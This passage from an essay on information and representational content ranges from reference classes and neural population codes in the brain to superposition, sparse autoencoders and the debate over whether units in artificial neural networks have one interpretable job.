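The weights are the same in every row, and any image that appears in all three collections produces the same activations each time. Yet on the strict account, firing carries the information "dog" only in the first collection. On graded accounts, it carries this information in all three, but in different amounts.

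Information based on the firing rates would still depend on which dogs are in the collection. Those rates stay the same here, but they are also averages over a class. If the 10 dogs that the unit misses are the only huskies in the set, then the rate for huskies is zero, and a collection with more huskies would have a lower rate for dogs overall.

The reference class problem arises because every case belongs to many classes. A photograph of a grey animal in snow is also an animal photograph and a photograph from a particular phone. The probability of a dog given that the unit fires may differ between these classes, and nothing in the photograph determines which class to use. A common suggestion is to use the narrowest class for which we have enough data, but how much is enough depends on what we happen to have collected. In a deterministic network, the narrowest class contains only inputs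 identical to this one, so the probabilities are again 0 or 1.

Another suggestion is to look for correlations that hold across many classes. Scarantino and Piccinini call a correlation reliable if it would continue to hold in a range of future and counterfactual circumstances. Stegmann uses the quail tracks to show how a correlation's reliability differs from its strength. The tracks might raise the probability of quail by 94% in a forest without pheasants, but by only 54% if pheasants lived there too. By this standard, the dog unit's 0.95 is not very reliable, because it falls to 0.66 when there are ten times as many wolves. But we still have to decide which changes in circumstances matter. A natural collection of photographs would be half wolves only if someone were interested in wolves. For the same reason, we can't just call the absence of wolves a channel condition, since whether it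 is stable depends on where we intend to use the network.

The training data can be the wrong reference class for telling what a firing indicates now, although it may seem the obvious choice because those images shaped the weights. Suppose that a company trains a network at a kennel without wolves and sells copies to the kennel and to a wolf sanctuary. If most firings at the sanctuary are responses to wolves, a keeper there who relied on the training frequencies would usually be wrong. Those frequencies do help to explain why the unit exists, and they are historical facts that don't change when someone else becomes interested in the network, whatever the developers' reasons for choosing the images.

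The images a network receives in use are a better guide for the keeper, but they don't form a single class either. If the kennel and the sanctuary send the same photograph to one shared server, the network performs the same calculation for both. We could count all requests to the server, only those from one customer, or only those made at night. Each choice gives a probability that is objective in the sense that someone could be wrong about it. But the right choice depends on what we want to know, such as whether the keeper should trust the label.

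According to Stegmann, Millikan gave up her account of correlations and came to regard natural information as an affordance, which is something the environment offers to a particular kind of user rather than an objective commodity. Her earlier account counted a correlation only if it was strong enough to have influenced how animals use a sign, through evolution or learning. A similar rule for networks would count only the correlations that affected training. This rule doesn't appeal to anyone's present interests, but it makes information depend on a user's history. Informational theories were meant to explain the use of signs by the information they already carry.

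## What neural population codes show about noisy, distributed signals

Probabilities are easier to find in a brain than in a trained network. When an animal sees the same picture twice, a neuron in its visual cortex usually fires a different number of times, so the probability of a particular response to that picture lies between 0 and 1. Because no single neuron is reliable, neuroscientists have spent decades working out how a population code, the joint activity of many noisy and broadly tuned neurons, can carry precise information.

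### Tuning curves and the population vector

A tuning curve gives a neuron's average firing rate for each value of a stimulus. Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2003), in *Inference and Computation with Population Codes*, take their first example from the cricket, which detects predators by the air currents they cause. Four of its neurons respond to wind from direction s at an average rate of about

f(s) = r × cos(s − p)

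where r is the neuron's maximum rate, about 40 spikes per second, and p is its preferred direction. Where the cosine is negative, the neuron is silent. The four preferred directions are roughly 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°.

Wind from 60° makes the 45° neuron fire at 38.6 spikes per second on average and the 135° neuron at 10.4. The first rate alone is ambiguous because wind from 30° also produces it, but the 135° neuron is silent when the wind is from 30°. We can combine the rates by drawing an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, with a length proportional to its rate, and adding the arrows to get the population vector. With the average rates, this vector points to 60°. If noise changed the rates to 42 and 8, it would point to about 56°.

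Georgopoulos (1986), working with Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner, applied this method to monkeys that reached from a central button to one of eight others. Of 282 neurons in the motor cortex, 224 fired at rates that followed the cosine of the angle between the movement and the neuron's own preferred direction. None of the neurons responded to only one or two neighbouring directions. Yet the sum of the 224 arrows, called the population vector, pointed very close to the direction of the actual movement. In related experiments, monkeys had to wait up to three seconds before moving, and the population vector already pointed in the direction of the coming movement during the wait.

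### How precise a population can be

The population vector doesn't account for how noisy each neuron is. Better methods start from P(r|s), the probability of the observed rates r given the stimulus s. The maximum likelihood method chooses the s that makes r most probable. Bayesian methods also use the prior probability of each stimulus to calculate P(s|r). For the cricket's four neurons, Pouget and colleagues found that both methods were slightly more accurate on average than the population vector. Experimenters can measure P(r|s) by repeating a stimulus many times. The prior still depends on a reference class, in this case on how often predators approach from each direction.

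Fisher information measures how much the activity is likely to differ between two slightly different stimuli. If a neuron's noise follows a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ, its Fisher information is

I = f′(s)² / σ²

where f′(s) is the slope of the tuning curve. A theorem called the Cramér–Rao bound states that no unbiased estimate of s can have a variance smaller than 1/I. When neurons have independent noise, their Fisher information adds up, so with N similar neurons the typical error is at least

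σ / (|f′(s)| × √N)

For example, if each neuron's firing rate changes by 0.5 spikes per second for each degree of orientation, with noise of 5 spikes per second, one neuron gives an error of 10°, 100 neurons give 1°, and 10,000 give 0.1°. Halving the error takes four times as many neurons.

A neuron contributes nothing to fine discriminations at the peak of its tuning curve, because Fisher information depends on the curve's slope, which is zero there. The most useful cells for distinguishing 44° from 46° are those that prefer orientations some way to either side. The cell that fires most at 45°, which a researcher would naturally label the 45° cell, is useless for this task. The stimulus that excites a cell most is therefore a poor guide to what the cell adds to the population.

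Population codes are also hard to reconcile with the strict account. In the cricket model, a neuron never fires unless the wind is within 90° of its preferred direction, so on the strict account even one spike carries the information that the wind is in that range. But the model cells that Pouget and colleagues use for the visual cortex fire at an average of 5 spikes per second or more at every orientation, with Poisson noise, so any pattern of spikes can occur at any orientation. On the strict account, a million such cells would carry no information about orientation, even though someone could estimate it from their spikes to within a small fraction of a degree. Dretske can't treat this noise as a channel condition, just as he can't treat the random errors in Suppes's gauge as one.

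### Noise that neurons share

Adding neurons reduces the error so quickly only if their noise is independent. In real brains, neurons often fluctuate together while the stimulus stays the same, which neuroscientists call noise correlation. This correlation can make the stimulus easier to decode. Suppose one neuron's rate depends on the stimulus plus some noise, and a second neuron's rate depends only on the same noise. The second neuron carries no information about the stimulus by itself, but subtracting its rate from the first neuron's removes the noise. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) derives the general condition under which adding a neuron increases the information, and neurons that don't respond to the stimulus can meet it.

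The harmful kind of correlation makes the whole population fluctuate as it would if the stimulus had changed. Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues called such fluctuations differential correlations. If the population sometimes responds to a 45° edge exactly as it usually responds to a 46° edge, no decoder can tell the two situations apart, however many neurons it reads. Suppose this shared fluctuation has a standard deviation of 1° in the earlier example. The variance of the best estimate is then 100/N + 1, in square degrees:

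| Neurons | Error with independent noise | Error with the shared fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | 10.05° |
| 100 | 1° | 1.41° |
| 10,000 | 0.1° | 1.005° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01° | 1.00° |

We should expect some noise of this kind. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* points out that neurons in the cortex receive their input from a smaller population, so they inherit any noise in that input along with the signal. By the data processing inequality, the cortex can't have more information about an edge than the eye sends it.

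Researchers still dispute whether this limit matters in practice. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations shows signatures of information-limiting correlations* (2021), Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues recorded about 330 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of mice watching moving stripes. When they removed the correlations by shuffling the trials separately for each neuron, information about the direction of motion grew in proportion to the number of neurons. In the original data it grew more slowly. They fitted a curve with the same form as the example above and predicted that tens of thousands of the area's hundreds of thousands of neurons would carry 95% of the information.

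Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once and used the activity to distinguish orientations that differed by only about 0.35°. Moosavi and colleagues reanalysed this project's recordings of roughly 20,000 neurons in each of five mice. They found that the largest shared fluctuations overlap with the changes caused by the stimulus, but not enough to stop information about the stimulus from growing as more neurons are included. In one mouse, the information grew roughly as the square root of the number of neurons. At that rate, halving the error takes about 15 times as many neurons, rather than the four times needed if the noise is independent.

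Moosavi and colleagues also showed that one method used in an earlier report of a limit finds a limit even in simulated data that have none. A saturating curve can fit a small sample well whether or not the information saturates, which weakens the prediction of Kafashan and colleagues. But the new result is also an extrapolation. The information must stop growing at some point because the retina supplies a limited amount, which the theory leaves out. The recordings suggest that shared noise within the visual cortex does not stop this growth at the population sizes observed so far.

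### Firing as a probability distribution

So far, the aim has been to extract a single best estimate of the stimulus. Zemel, Dayan and Pouget (1998) instead examined how a population's activity could encode a whole probability distribution over the stimulus, which would help an animal combine evidence from different sources. In an experiment by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, for example, people judged the height of a bar by sight and touch, and gave more weight to whichever sense was less variable.

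Two neurons are enough to show how such a code could work. The stimulus moves either right or left, with equal probability. In each short interval, the first neuron fires 6 spikes on average for rightward motion and 2 for leftward motion, while the second does the reverse. If their noise is independent and Poisson, the odds in favour of rightward motion are 3 to the power of the difference between the two counts:

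| Spikes from first neuron | Spikes from second neuron | Odds of rightward motion | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 2 | 729 to 1 | 0.999 |
| 10, over two intervals | 8, over two intervals | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |

All three rows favour rightward motion, but with different degrees of confidence. In the last row, the neurons fire 5 and 4 spikes in each of two successive intervals. Each interval gives odds of 3 to 1, which multiply to 9 to 1. Adding the spikes across the intervals gives the same odds, so a later neuron that only counts spikes can combine the evidence correctly.

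The same holds for many neurons and a continuous range of directions. If all directions are equally likely beforehand and the population's total average firing is the same for each, then

log P(s | spikes) = Σ nₐ log fₐ(s) + constant

where nₐ is the number of spikes from neuron a and fₐ is its tuning curve. The calculation relies on the noise. If each neuron always fired exactly its average number of spikes, a count of 5 would never occur, and a count of 6 would make the direction certain. Echeveste and Lengyel (2018), in *The Redemption of Noise*, accordingly describe neural variability as a vital part of this theory, which Wei Ji Ma and colleagues developed in 2006.

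In 2008, Jeffrey Beck and colleagues applied the theory to monkeys watching a cloud of moving dots. Some proportion of the dots, perhaps 51%, move in the same direction, and the rest move at random. The monkey earns a reward by moving its eyes in the shared direction. The researchers proposed a calculation with three stages. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) represent how probable each direction is at each moment. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) add up this activity over time, so they represent the probabilities given everything the monkey has seen. Finally, the brain works out the most probable direction and moves the eyes that way.

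The monkeys performed close to the best possible given the quality of their information, and the recordings were consistent with the proposal. Adding the spikes gives exactly the right answer only if the noise in the MT neurons is Poisson-like and uncorrelated, which is at best approximately true. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* (Huk and Meister, 2012) also cautions that a correlation between neural activity and a decision does not show which computation produces that activity.

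More recent recordings in LIP support the idea that evidence accumulates. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, monkeys judged whether dots were moving left or right. Their choices and reaction times fitted a model in which the monkeys added up noisy evidence until it reached a threshold. Pulses of motion lasting a tenth of a second affected both. But this task can't show that the brain represents a whole distribution. With two directions, a single running total determines both probabilities, as the difference between the spike counts does in the example, so the same activity could be described as representing either the total or the distribution.

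### Shea's argument

In *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors* (2014), Shea argues that this research supports Skyrms's view that a simple signal can have graded content. On this view, each pattern of firing in LIP would represent a different distribution over directions, even though no part of the pattern stands for a direction or a probability. In the two-neuron example, counts of 5 and 4 change the probabilities of right and left by +0.58 and −1 bits, which are the entries in Skyrms's vector.

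However, the firing in LIP also carries information about the activity in MT, the light reaching the retina, the number of dots moving together and where the monkey will look. Neuroscientists don't conclude that it represents all of these. According to Shea, they pick out the information that helps to explain how the monkey earns nearly as much reward as it could. Learning from rewards led the monkey's brain to be organised this way, so the task and the rewards help to determine the content.

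Shea presents this as an objection to the following argument. The probabilities of the states of the world, and of what the sender and receiver do, determine all the information a signal carries. So if information determines content, these probabilities determine content too. Shea agrees that the probabilities determine the information, but he denies that information determines content, because he holds that content also depends on how rewards stabilise the system.

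This criterion excludes some candidate contents that correlate with the firing. For example, MT activity is somewhat correlated with the rewarded eye movement. But if MT represented that movement, it would do so very inaccurately, and an inaccurate representation would not explain the monkey's success.

Skyrms could reply that the firing's content includes all of this information, and that scientists report only the part that interests them. But if the content included everything that correlates with the firing, attributing content would not identify which correlations the monkey relies on. Shea's case is also stronger because the experiment rewarded every direction equally. The probability of a direction was therefore always proportional to the reward the monkey could expect for choosing it. This meant the firing carried the same information about both, so no measure of information could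 be used to decide which one was the content.

Shea's criterion can't settle this choice either, since both descriptions explain the monkey's success equally well. Experimenters have to vary the rewards to separate them. Shea reports that the size of the reward strongly affects firing in LIP, which suggests that LIP represents expected reward. But he also reports that later results suggest it represents how important a stimulus is, whether good or bad. He acknowledges that rival accounts might remain equally good, and thinks only further research can show how often this happens.

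On Shea's account, each stage gets its content from the function of the whole system, whereas accounts based on signalling games treat each stage as the receiver of signals from the one before. Shea's approach seems to have an advantage for networks with many parts, because we needn't find a separate sender and receiver for every pattern of activity. Shea also requires a fairly direct link between the activity and its content. He suggests that the link is direct enough if a linear decoder can extract the content from the activity, but leaves open whether a less direct link would be enough.

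### What the brain decodes

The philosophers Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein object to the common view in neuroscience that decoding something from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. The decoder may rely on differences that the brain never uses. In the mouse recordings, a linear decoder could distinguish 45° from 46° on 95% of trials, while mice in behavioural tests needed a difference of about 29°. Stringer and colleagues concluded that later stages of processing, rather than noise in the visual cortex, limit what mice can discriminate. They added that mice might use the finer information for some other purpose that these tests don't measure.

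The neuroscientist Romain Brette criticises the idea of a neural code more generally. An experimenter knows which stimulus produced which response, but a neuron receives only spikes from other neurons. Experimenters measure a tuning curve by varying one property and holding the others constant. Outside the laboratory, brightness, contrast and position vary too, so many combinations can produce the same firing rate. Dretske's channel conditions raise a similar problem, because the experimenter holds constant conditions that the animal normally can't assume are constant.

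Defenders of population coding can accept much of this. Pouget and colleagues state that the brain almost never has a reason to decode a stimulus explicitly, and instead uses one population code to compute another and eventually to move muscles. On this view, a decoder only measures how much information is available. If rewards strengthen the connections that lead to correct eye movements, later neurons will come to respond appropriately to patterns of firing in MT without access to a list of what those patterns mean. A population can also distinguish properties that a single neuron cannot, as when the cricket's second neuron made it possible to tell wind from 30° apart from wind from 60°.

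Another reply is to look at the animal's choices for evidence that the brain uses a signal. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* describes methods for testing which of the many decodable signals influence behaviour. If the brain relies on a neuron, random changes in that neuron's firing should help predict the animal's choices even when the stimulus stays the same. But a neuron the brain ignores may pass this test if it shares noise with one the brain uses, so researchers need a good estimate of the noise correlations. In one task, Stringer and colleagues found that variability in the primary visual cortex could not explain the variability in mice's choices.

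The philosopher Frances Egan goes further and argues that content plays no role in scientific theories of the mind. Heemskerk accepts Egan's criteria for when content does explanatory work, but thinks some research meets them, including research on how people recognise faces. A high decoding score alone would not meet them, but the work on moving dots seems to me another plausible case because it uses content to explain why the monkeys succeed.

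### What transfers to artificial networks

Artificial units have no trial-to-trial noise unless engineers add it. As the noise's standard deviation σ shrinks to zero, Fisher information becomes infinite wherever the tuning curve's slope is not zero, much as mutual information does for continuous inputs. The theory of probabilistic population codes also no longer applies, because it calculates how probable each stimulus is from the spread of responses to a fixed stimulus. Without noise, there is no random error that averaging over more units could reduce.

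But if we ask what a network encodes about dogs, the images of dogs still vary in breed, lighting and background. This variation can act as noise, and the units share it because they all receive information from the same image. If a badly lit horse produces the same activations as a dog throughout a layer, combining more of that layer's units won't correct the mistake, just as adding neurons doesn't remove a fluctuation that looks like a change in the stimulus. Laboratory noise, however, is the variation in neural responses that remains when an experimenter repeats an identical stimulus, while the variation among dog images depends on which images we collect, so the reference class problem returns.

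The lessons about single neurons apply more directly to artificial networks. The images that activate a unit most may reveal little about what it contributes to a fine distinction, and a unit that is uninformative on its own can help by cancelling variation in others. Evidence can also add up in a similar way, since a language model converts its final scores into probabilities by a formula in which adding to a score multiplies the corresponding odds. These probabilities are the model's own estimates, and may differ from those someone would calculate from how its activations vary with the world.

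Showing what a system uses is much easier in practice for artificial networks than for brains. Georgopoulos had recordings from 224 neurons in the motor cortex, and even the largest mouse recordings covered only part of the visual system. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit, rerun the same input, and change one activation while keeping everything else upstream fixed. A decoder trained on activations is no better evidence of use than one trained on neurons, but researchers can follow it with an exact intervention. If they change the activations along the direction the decoder reads and the network's output stays the same, then the output did not depend on that change for that input. They can establish this without estimating shared noise.

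## Whether superposed activations carry determinate information

A complete recording of a network's units does not determine which features they encode, because a layer may encode more features than it has units. The cricket's four neurons all carried information about one quantity, the direction of the wind. A language model has to represent many thousands of possible topics in a vector of only a few thousand numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, it represents features as overlapping directions. The same activations could then fit several descriptions of the input, and it is unclear whether they carry definite information about any of them.

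### Why rare features can share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to compress a list of features and then restore it. The network turns the list x into a shorter vector h, and then computes an estimate x′ of the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. To recover a feature's value, the network computes how far h extends along that direction, adds a bias b, and replaces any negative result with zero.

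In one experiment, the network had to store five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. A larger network with 400 features and 30 dimensions also stored more features as they became rarer.

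Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. A feature's direction is useful whenever the feature is active, so the benefit of storing it is roughly proportional to p. When only one feature is active, its overlap with another feature's direction produces a small false reading, which a negative bias can remove. Serious interference usually requires two active features, and any given pair are both active with probability p², or once in 10,000 inputs if p is 0.01. Elhage and colleagues also found that their networks tended to assign perpendicular directions to features that often occur together, which reduces interference where it would do the most harm.

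Features can overlap much less in larger vectors. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016, compared with 0.31 for neighbouring corners of the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much carries over from toy models to real networks.

### Working through the pentagon

Let the five features be unit vectors 72° apart, numbered in order around the circle, so that features 2 and 5 are the neighbours of feature 1. If both neighbours are active at strength 1, each contributes cos 72°, or 0.309, along feature 1's direction, and their sideways components cancel. Together the neighbours produce the same vector as feature 1 alone at strength 0.618.

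Suppose that each feature is active with probability p, independently, and that an active feature is equally likely to be weak (0.618) or strong (1). Of the 243 possible combinations, five give this vector:

| Active features | Probability beforehand | Given the vector, p = 0.01 | Given the vector, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 weak | (p/2)(1 − p)⁴ | 99.5% | 80.9% |
| 2 and 5 strong | (p/2)²(1 − p)³ | 0.5% | 17.3% |
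| 1, 4 and 5 weak, 2 strong | (p/2)⁴(1 − p) | almost 0 | 0.8% |
| 1, 2 and 3 weak, 5 strong | (p/2)⁴(1 − p) | almost 0 | 0.8% |
| 1, 2 and 5 strong, 3 and 4 weak | (p/2)⁵ | almost 0 | 0.2% |

Feature 1 is active in every row except the second, so the probability that it is active given the vector is 0.995 if p is 0.01 and about 0.83 if p is 0.3.

On the strict account, the vector does not in either case carry the information that feature 1 is active, and this would hold even if p were one in a billion. It carries only the information that either feature 1 is active or features 2 and 5 both are. But this verdict depends on the exact angles of the features. If training had left feature 2 at 72.01° instead of 72°, every combination that includes feature 2 would give a slightly different vector. Only the first row of the table would fit the original vector, so that vector would make it certain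 that feature 1 is active.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost certainly give a language model different vectors, so language models are probably like the slightly irregular pentagon. On the strict account, then, a language model need not lose any information about its prompt through superposition. Superposition makes different sets of features produce *nearly* the same vector, which matters only if something obscures the difference.

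Graded accounts give a more stable answer, because moving one direction by a hundredth of a degree makes no practical difference to anyone who measures the vector with a little error. However, the information gained depends on how common the features are, and therefore on the reference class. If the probability of feature 1 starts at 0.01, the vector raises it to 0.995, a gain of 6.6 bits, but if it starts at 0.3, the vector raises it to 0.83, a gain of 1.5 bits.

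A limited reader can extract a different amount of information again. A reader like the one in the toy networks measures only how far the vector extends along feature 1's direction, subtracts 0.31, and replaces negative results with zero. When feature 1 is inactive, one active neighbour leaves the output at zero, but two can make it positive. Averaged over all the vectors that can occur, a positive output means that feature 1 is active with probability 0.99 if p is 0.01, and 0.87 if p is 0.3. The reader also misses some appearances of feature 1, because features 3 and 4 point away from it and can cancel it. It detects about 99% of them when p is 0.01, but only 68% when p is 0.3.

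### Units that respond to unrelated things

Three complaints about indeterminacy are easy to confuse: that a single unit responds to unrelated things, that a single vector fits several combinations of features, and that the same activations can be divided into features in several ways.

A unit that responds to apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. In the best-known example, one unit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition would produce units like this, but so would other causes. A network could store three features in three dimensions, with no overlap, and still have units that respond to all three because the features' directions don't line up with the units.

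The best reply is that an ambiguous unit need not make the whole layer ambiguous, because other units can resolve the ambiguity, as the cricket's other neurons do. Later layers also receive signals from many units at once.

The things a unit responds to are sometimes more closely related than they look. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical person who has never heard of entropy and finds a unit that tracks it. The unit's activation rises when a system gets warmer, but also when two separate gases mix, so the person concludes that the unit is polysemantic. Whether a unit responds to one thing can also depend on how finely we describe its inputs. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning at the level of mammals and several at the level of species.

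This second reply creates a problem for theories of content, because someone can nearly always find a broader description. If the response to cats is no error because the content is "mammal", then the response to badly lit horses might be no error because the content is "dog or badly lit horse". We need some evidence that the network itself treats the cases alike, beyond the fact that we can describe them together.

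### Vectors that fit several combinations

The pentagon example suggests that a vector can fit several combinations of features without being very ambiguous. When features are rare, one of the combinations is usually far more probable than the others. Many of the combinations may also never occur, since features in real text are not independent. For example, if no one writes about tax law and volcanoes together, a vector that could in principle mean "French cookery" or "tax law and volcanoes" is not very ambiguous.

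The reply weakens as more features become active at once. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions and features of strength 1, the interference in the reading for any one feature has a standard deviation of about √k/64, where k is the number of other active features. This is about 0.16 for 100 other active features and 0.49 for 1,000. With 1,000, interference would often exceed a simple threshold set low enough to detect a weakly active feature. The remaining ambiguity therefore depends on how many features are active and how their directions are arranged, which are empirical questions.

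### Activations that divide in several ways

Knowing the exact vector and the exact input would not settle how to divide the vector into features. Suppose that an invented layer with two units receives images of red or blue squares and circles. The first unit outputs 1 if the shape is red, the second outputs 1 if it is square, and otherwise they output 0:

| Image | Activations | Features "red" and "square" | Features "red circle", "blue square" and "red square" |
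|---|---|---|---|
| red square | (1, 1) | both active | only "red square" active |
| red circle | (1, 0) | "red" active | only "red circle" active |
| blue square | (0, 1) | "square" active | only "blue square" active |
| blue circle | (0, 0) | none active | none active |

Both divisions reproduce every activation exactly. On the strict account, the vector (1, 1) carries the information that the shape is red, that it is square, and that it is a red square, so the information it carries is no reason to prefer either division. Mutual information doesn't help either, because it is the same whichever list of features we use to describe the vectors.

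We could choose which features to use by looking at what the rest of the network responds to. If a later unit uses redness in the same way for squares and circles, "red" is a useful feature. If another unit responds only to red squares, "red square" is useful too. This bases the choice on facts about the network instead of making it arbitrarily, but those facts may support more than one division into features, since a network can contain both kinds of unit.

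It also matters whether features correspond to directions, as was assumed in the pentagon example. Hewitt (2026) tested this in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. Hewitt trained one direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was applied. At one strength, for example, it made the responses negative in tone. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards a task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third one. Neither result should be possible if a vector's direction always stood for one feature and its length for that feature's strength.

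Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so the model may never produce anything like them when it processes ordinary text. He replies that nobody has defined which vectors are natural in a way that excludes his, and that vectors from other methods are no more natural. His result is a strong reason not to assume that a vector added from outside has a simple meaning. It is weaker evidence about the activations that occur in normal use, which are the ones a theory of content has to explain. Hewitt accepts that some directions may work linearly.

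### Sparse autoencoders

For several years, the main method of finding features was to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a long list. It minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where a larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer or weaker features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), from Anthropic's series Transformer Circuits Thread, applied the method to a one-layer language model and looked for more features than the layer had units. Later autoencoders with up to 34 million features, trained on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, yielded features that responded to the same concept in several languages and even in images.

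These results show that superposed activations can contain recognisable parts, but not that the network uses those parts. In the layer with coloured shapes, training the autoencoder would favour the list with "red square" because it gives a lower total feature strength. If "red" and "square" are directions of length 1, a red square has a total strength of 2 when represented by both, but a strength of only √2, or 1.41, when represented by a dedicated direction. The direction for "red" would then be active only for red circles, although the first unit also responds to red squares. Researchers call this absorption, because a specific feature has taken over some cases of a general one. In feature splitting, a related fault, a larger autoencoder breaks one feature into several narrower ones. Barez and colleagues also list duplicated features, and features that change when researchers retrain the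 same kind of autoencoder from a different random start.

Autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from replacing a language model's activations at one layer with the output of the best autoencoders then available. The model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power, so whatever the autoencoders left out was important to its predictions.

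Autoencoders also give plausible results for networks with random weights, which is awkward for anyone who treats the features as learned representations. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this with a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues report that probes and even some causal methods can be equally misleading, and recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

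The comparison slightly understates what the autoencoders find. The salmon's brain carried no information about the photographs, whereas a random network's activations depend on its input and can preserve much of its structure. A feature that an autoencoder finds there may therefore carry information about the input, but it can't be evidence of what the network learned in training or what it uses the information for.

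### Circuits made of ordinary units

If polysemantic units were hopelessly ambiguous, explaining a model's behaviour in terms of units should take a very large number of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They studied the transformer's MLP layers, which alternate with its attention layers. Each unit in an MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to its own total input.

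The task was to produce the right form of a verb, such as "are" after "The parents". Arora and colleagues estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's output, kept the units with the highest scores, and set all the others to their average activations. With about 200 units kept, out of more than 450,000 in these layers, the model favored the correct form almost as strongly as before. The circuits made from these units were about as small as those made from autoencoder features. Units had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the output of the whole MLP layer, which mixes the contributions of separate units. Circuits based on that output were about 100 times larger.

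They then traced how the model answered questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For this one, they found 257 important units and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including a "Texas" group and a "say a capital" group. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single unit from the "say a capital" group could change the model's first choice from the capital to the state.

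This is much better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, because changing the units changed the answer in a predictable way. But Arora and colleagues chose the 23 units by hand, and adjusting the "state" group had no effect on the first choice. A unit can also have a clear role in one task and an unrelated role in another, so finding a small circuit for each task doesn't rule out a great deal of polysemanticity across tasks.

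### The evidence that most units have one main job

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition, which he had helped to find in InceptionV1. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a circuit that seemed to spread information about cars into units for dogs, for later units to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later unit reads that combination of units. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he thinks the unit for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share.

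Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn. With the same data and model size, 99 to 100% of the units in the last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. In smaller versions, units covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. This conflicts with the simplest account of superposition, in which a network that runs out of units combines unrelated things in a single unit.

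Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A unit's activation in this model can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. He attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to units whose jobs expand to neighbouring cases during training. One unit that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

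The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before we ignore it, as Cammarata acknowledges. A unit for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who counts these as separate jobs will get a lower figure. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

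In Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined a Qwen model that sends each token to a few groups of units, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. They traced which earlier components made each unit fire and which later ones used its output. Most units had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote descriptions of the units, and a second model used them to judge whether a unit would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the comparison passages were random text.

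Random text is an easy test here. Similarly, a description of the dog unit as responding to dogs would do very well on random images, because few of them show wolves. To distinguish "dog" from "dog or wolf", one has to test the description on wolves. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

The finding that strong activations matter most conflicts with earlier work. Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a unit's highest activations accounted for a very small part of its causal effect, and that weaker activations often came from very different inputs. They proposed describing a unit as a weighted combination of concepts. If their results hold, a description based on strong activations would cover little of what the unit does.

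*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test with weak activations to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its units on each token to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss, while the largest had to keep 21.5%. But the number of units rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire's study had left untouched an expert that is always on in its model. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active units under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. These results show how many units a model needs, but they don't test the claim about one main job.

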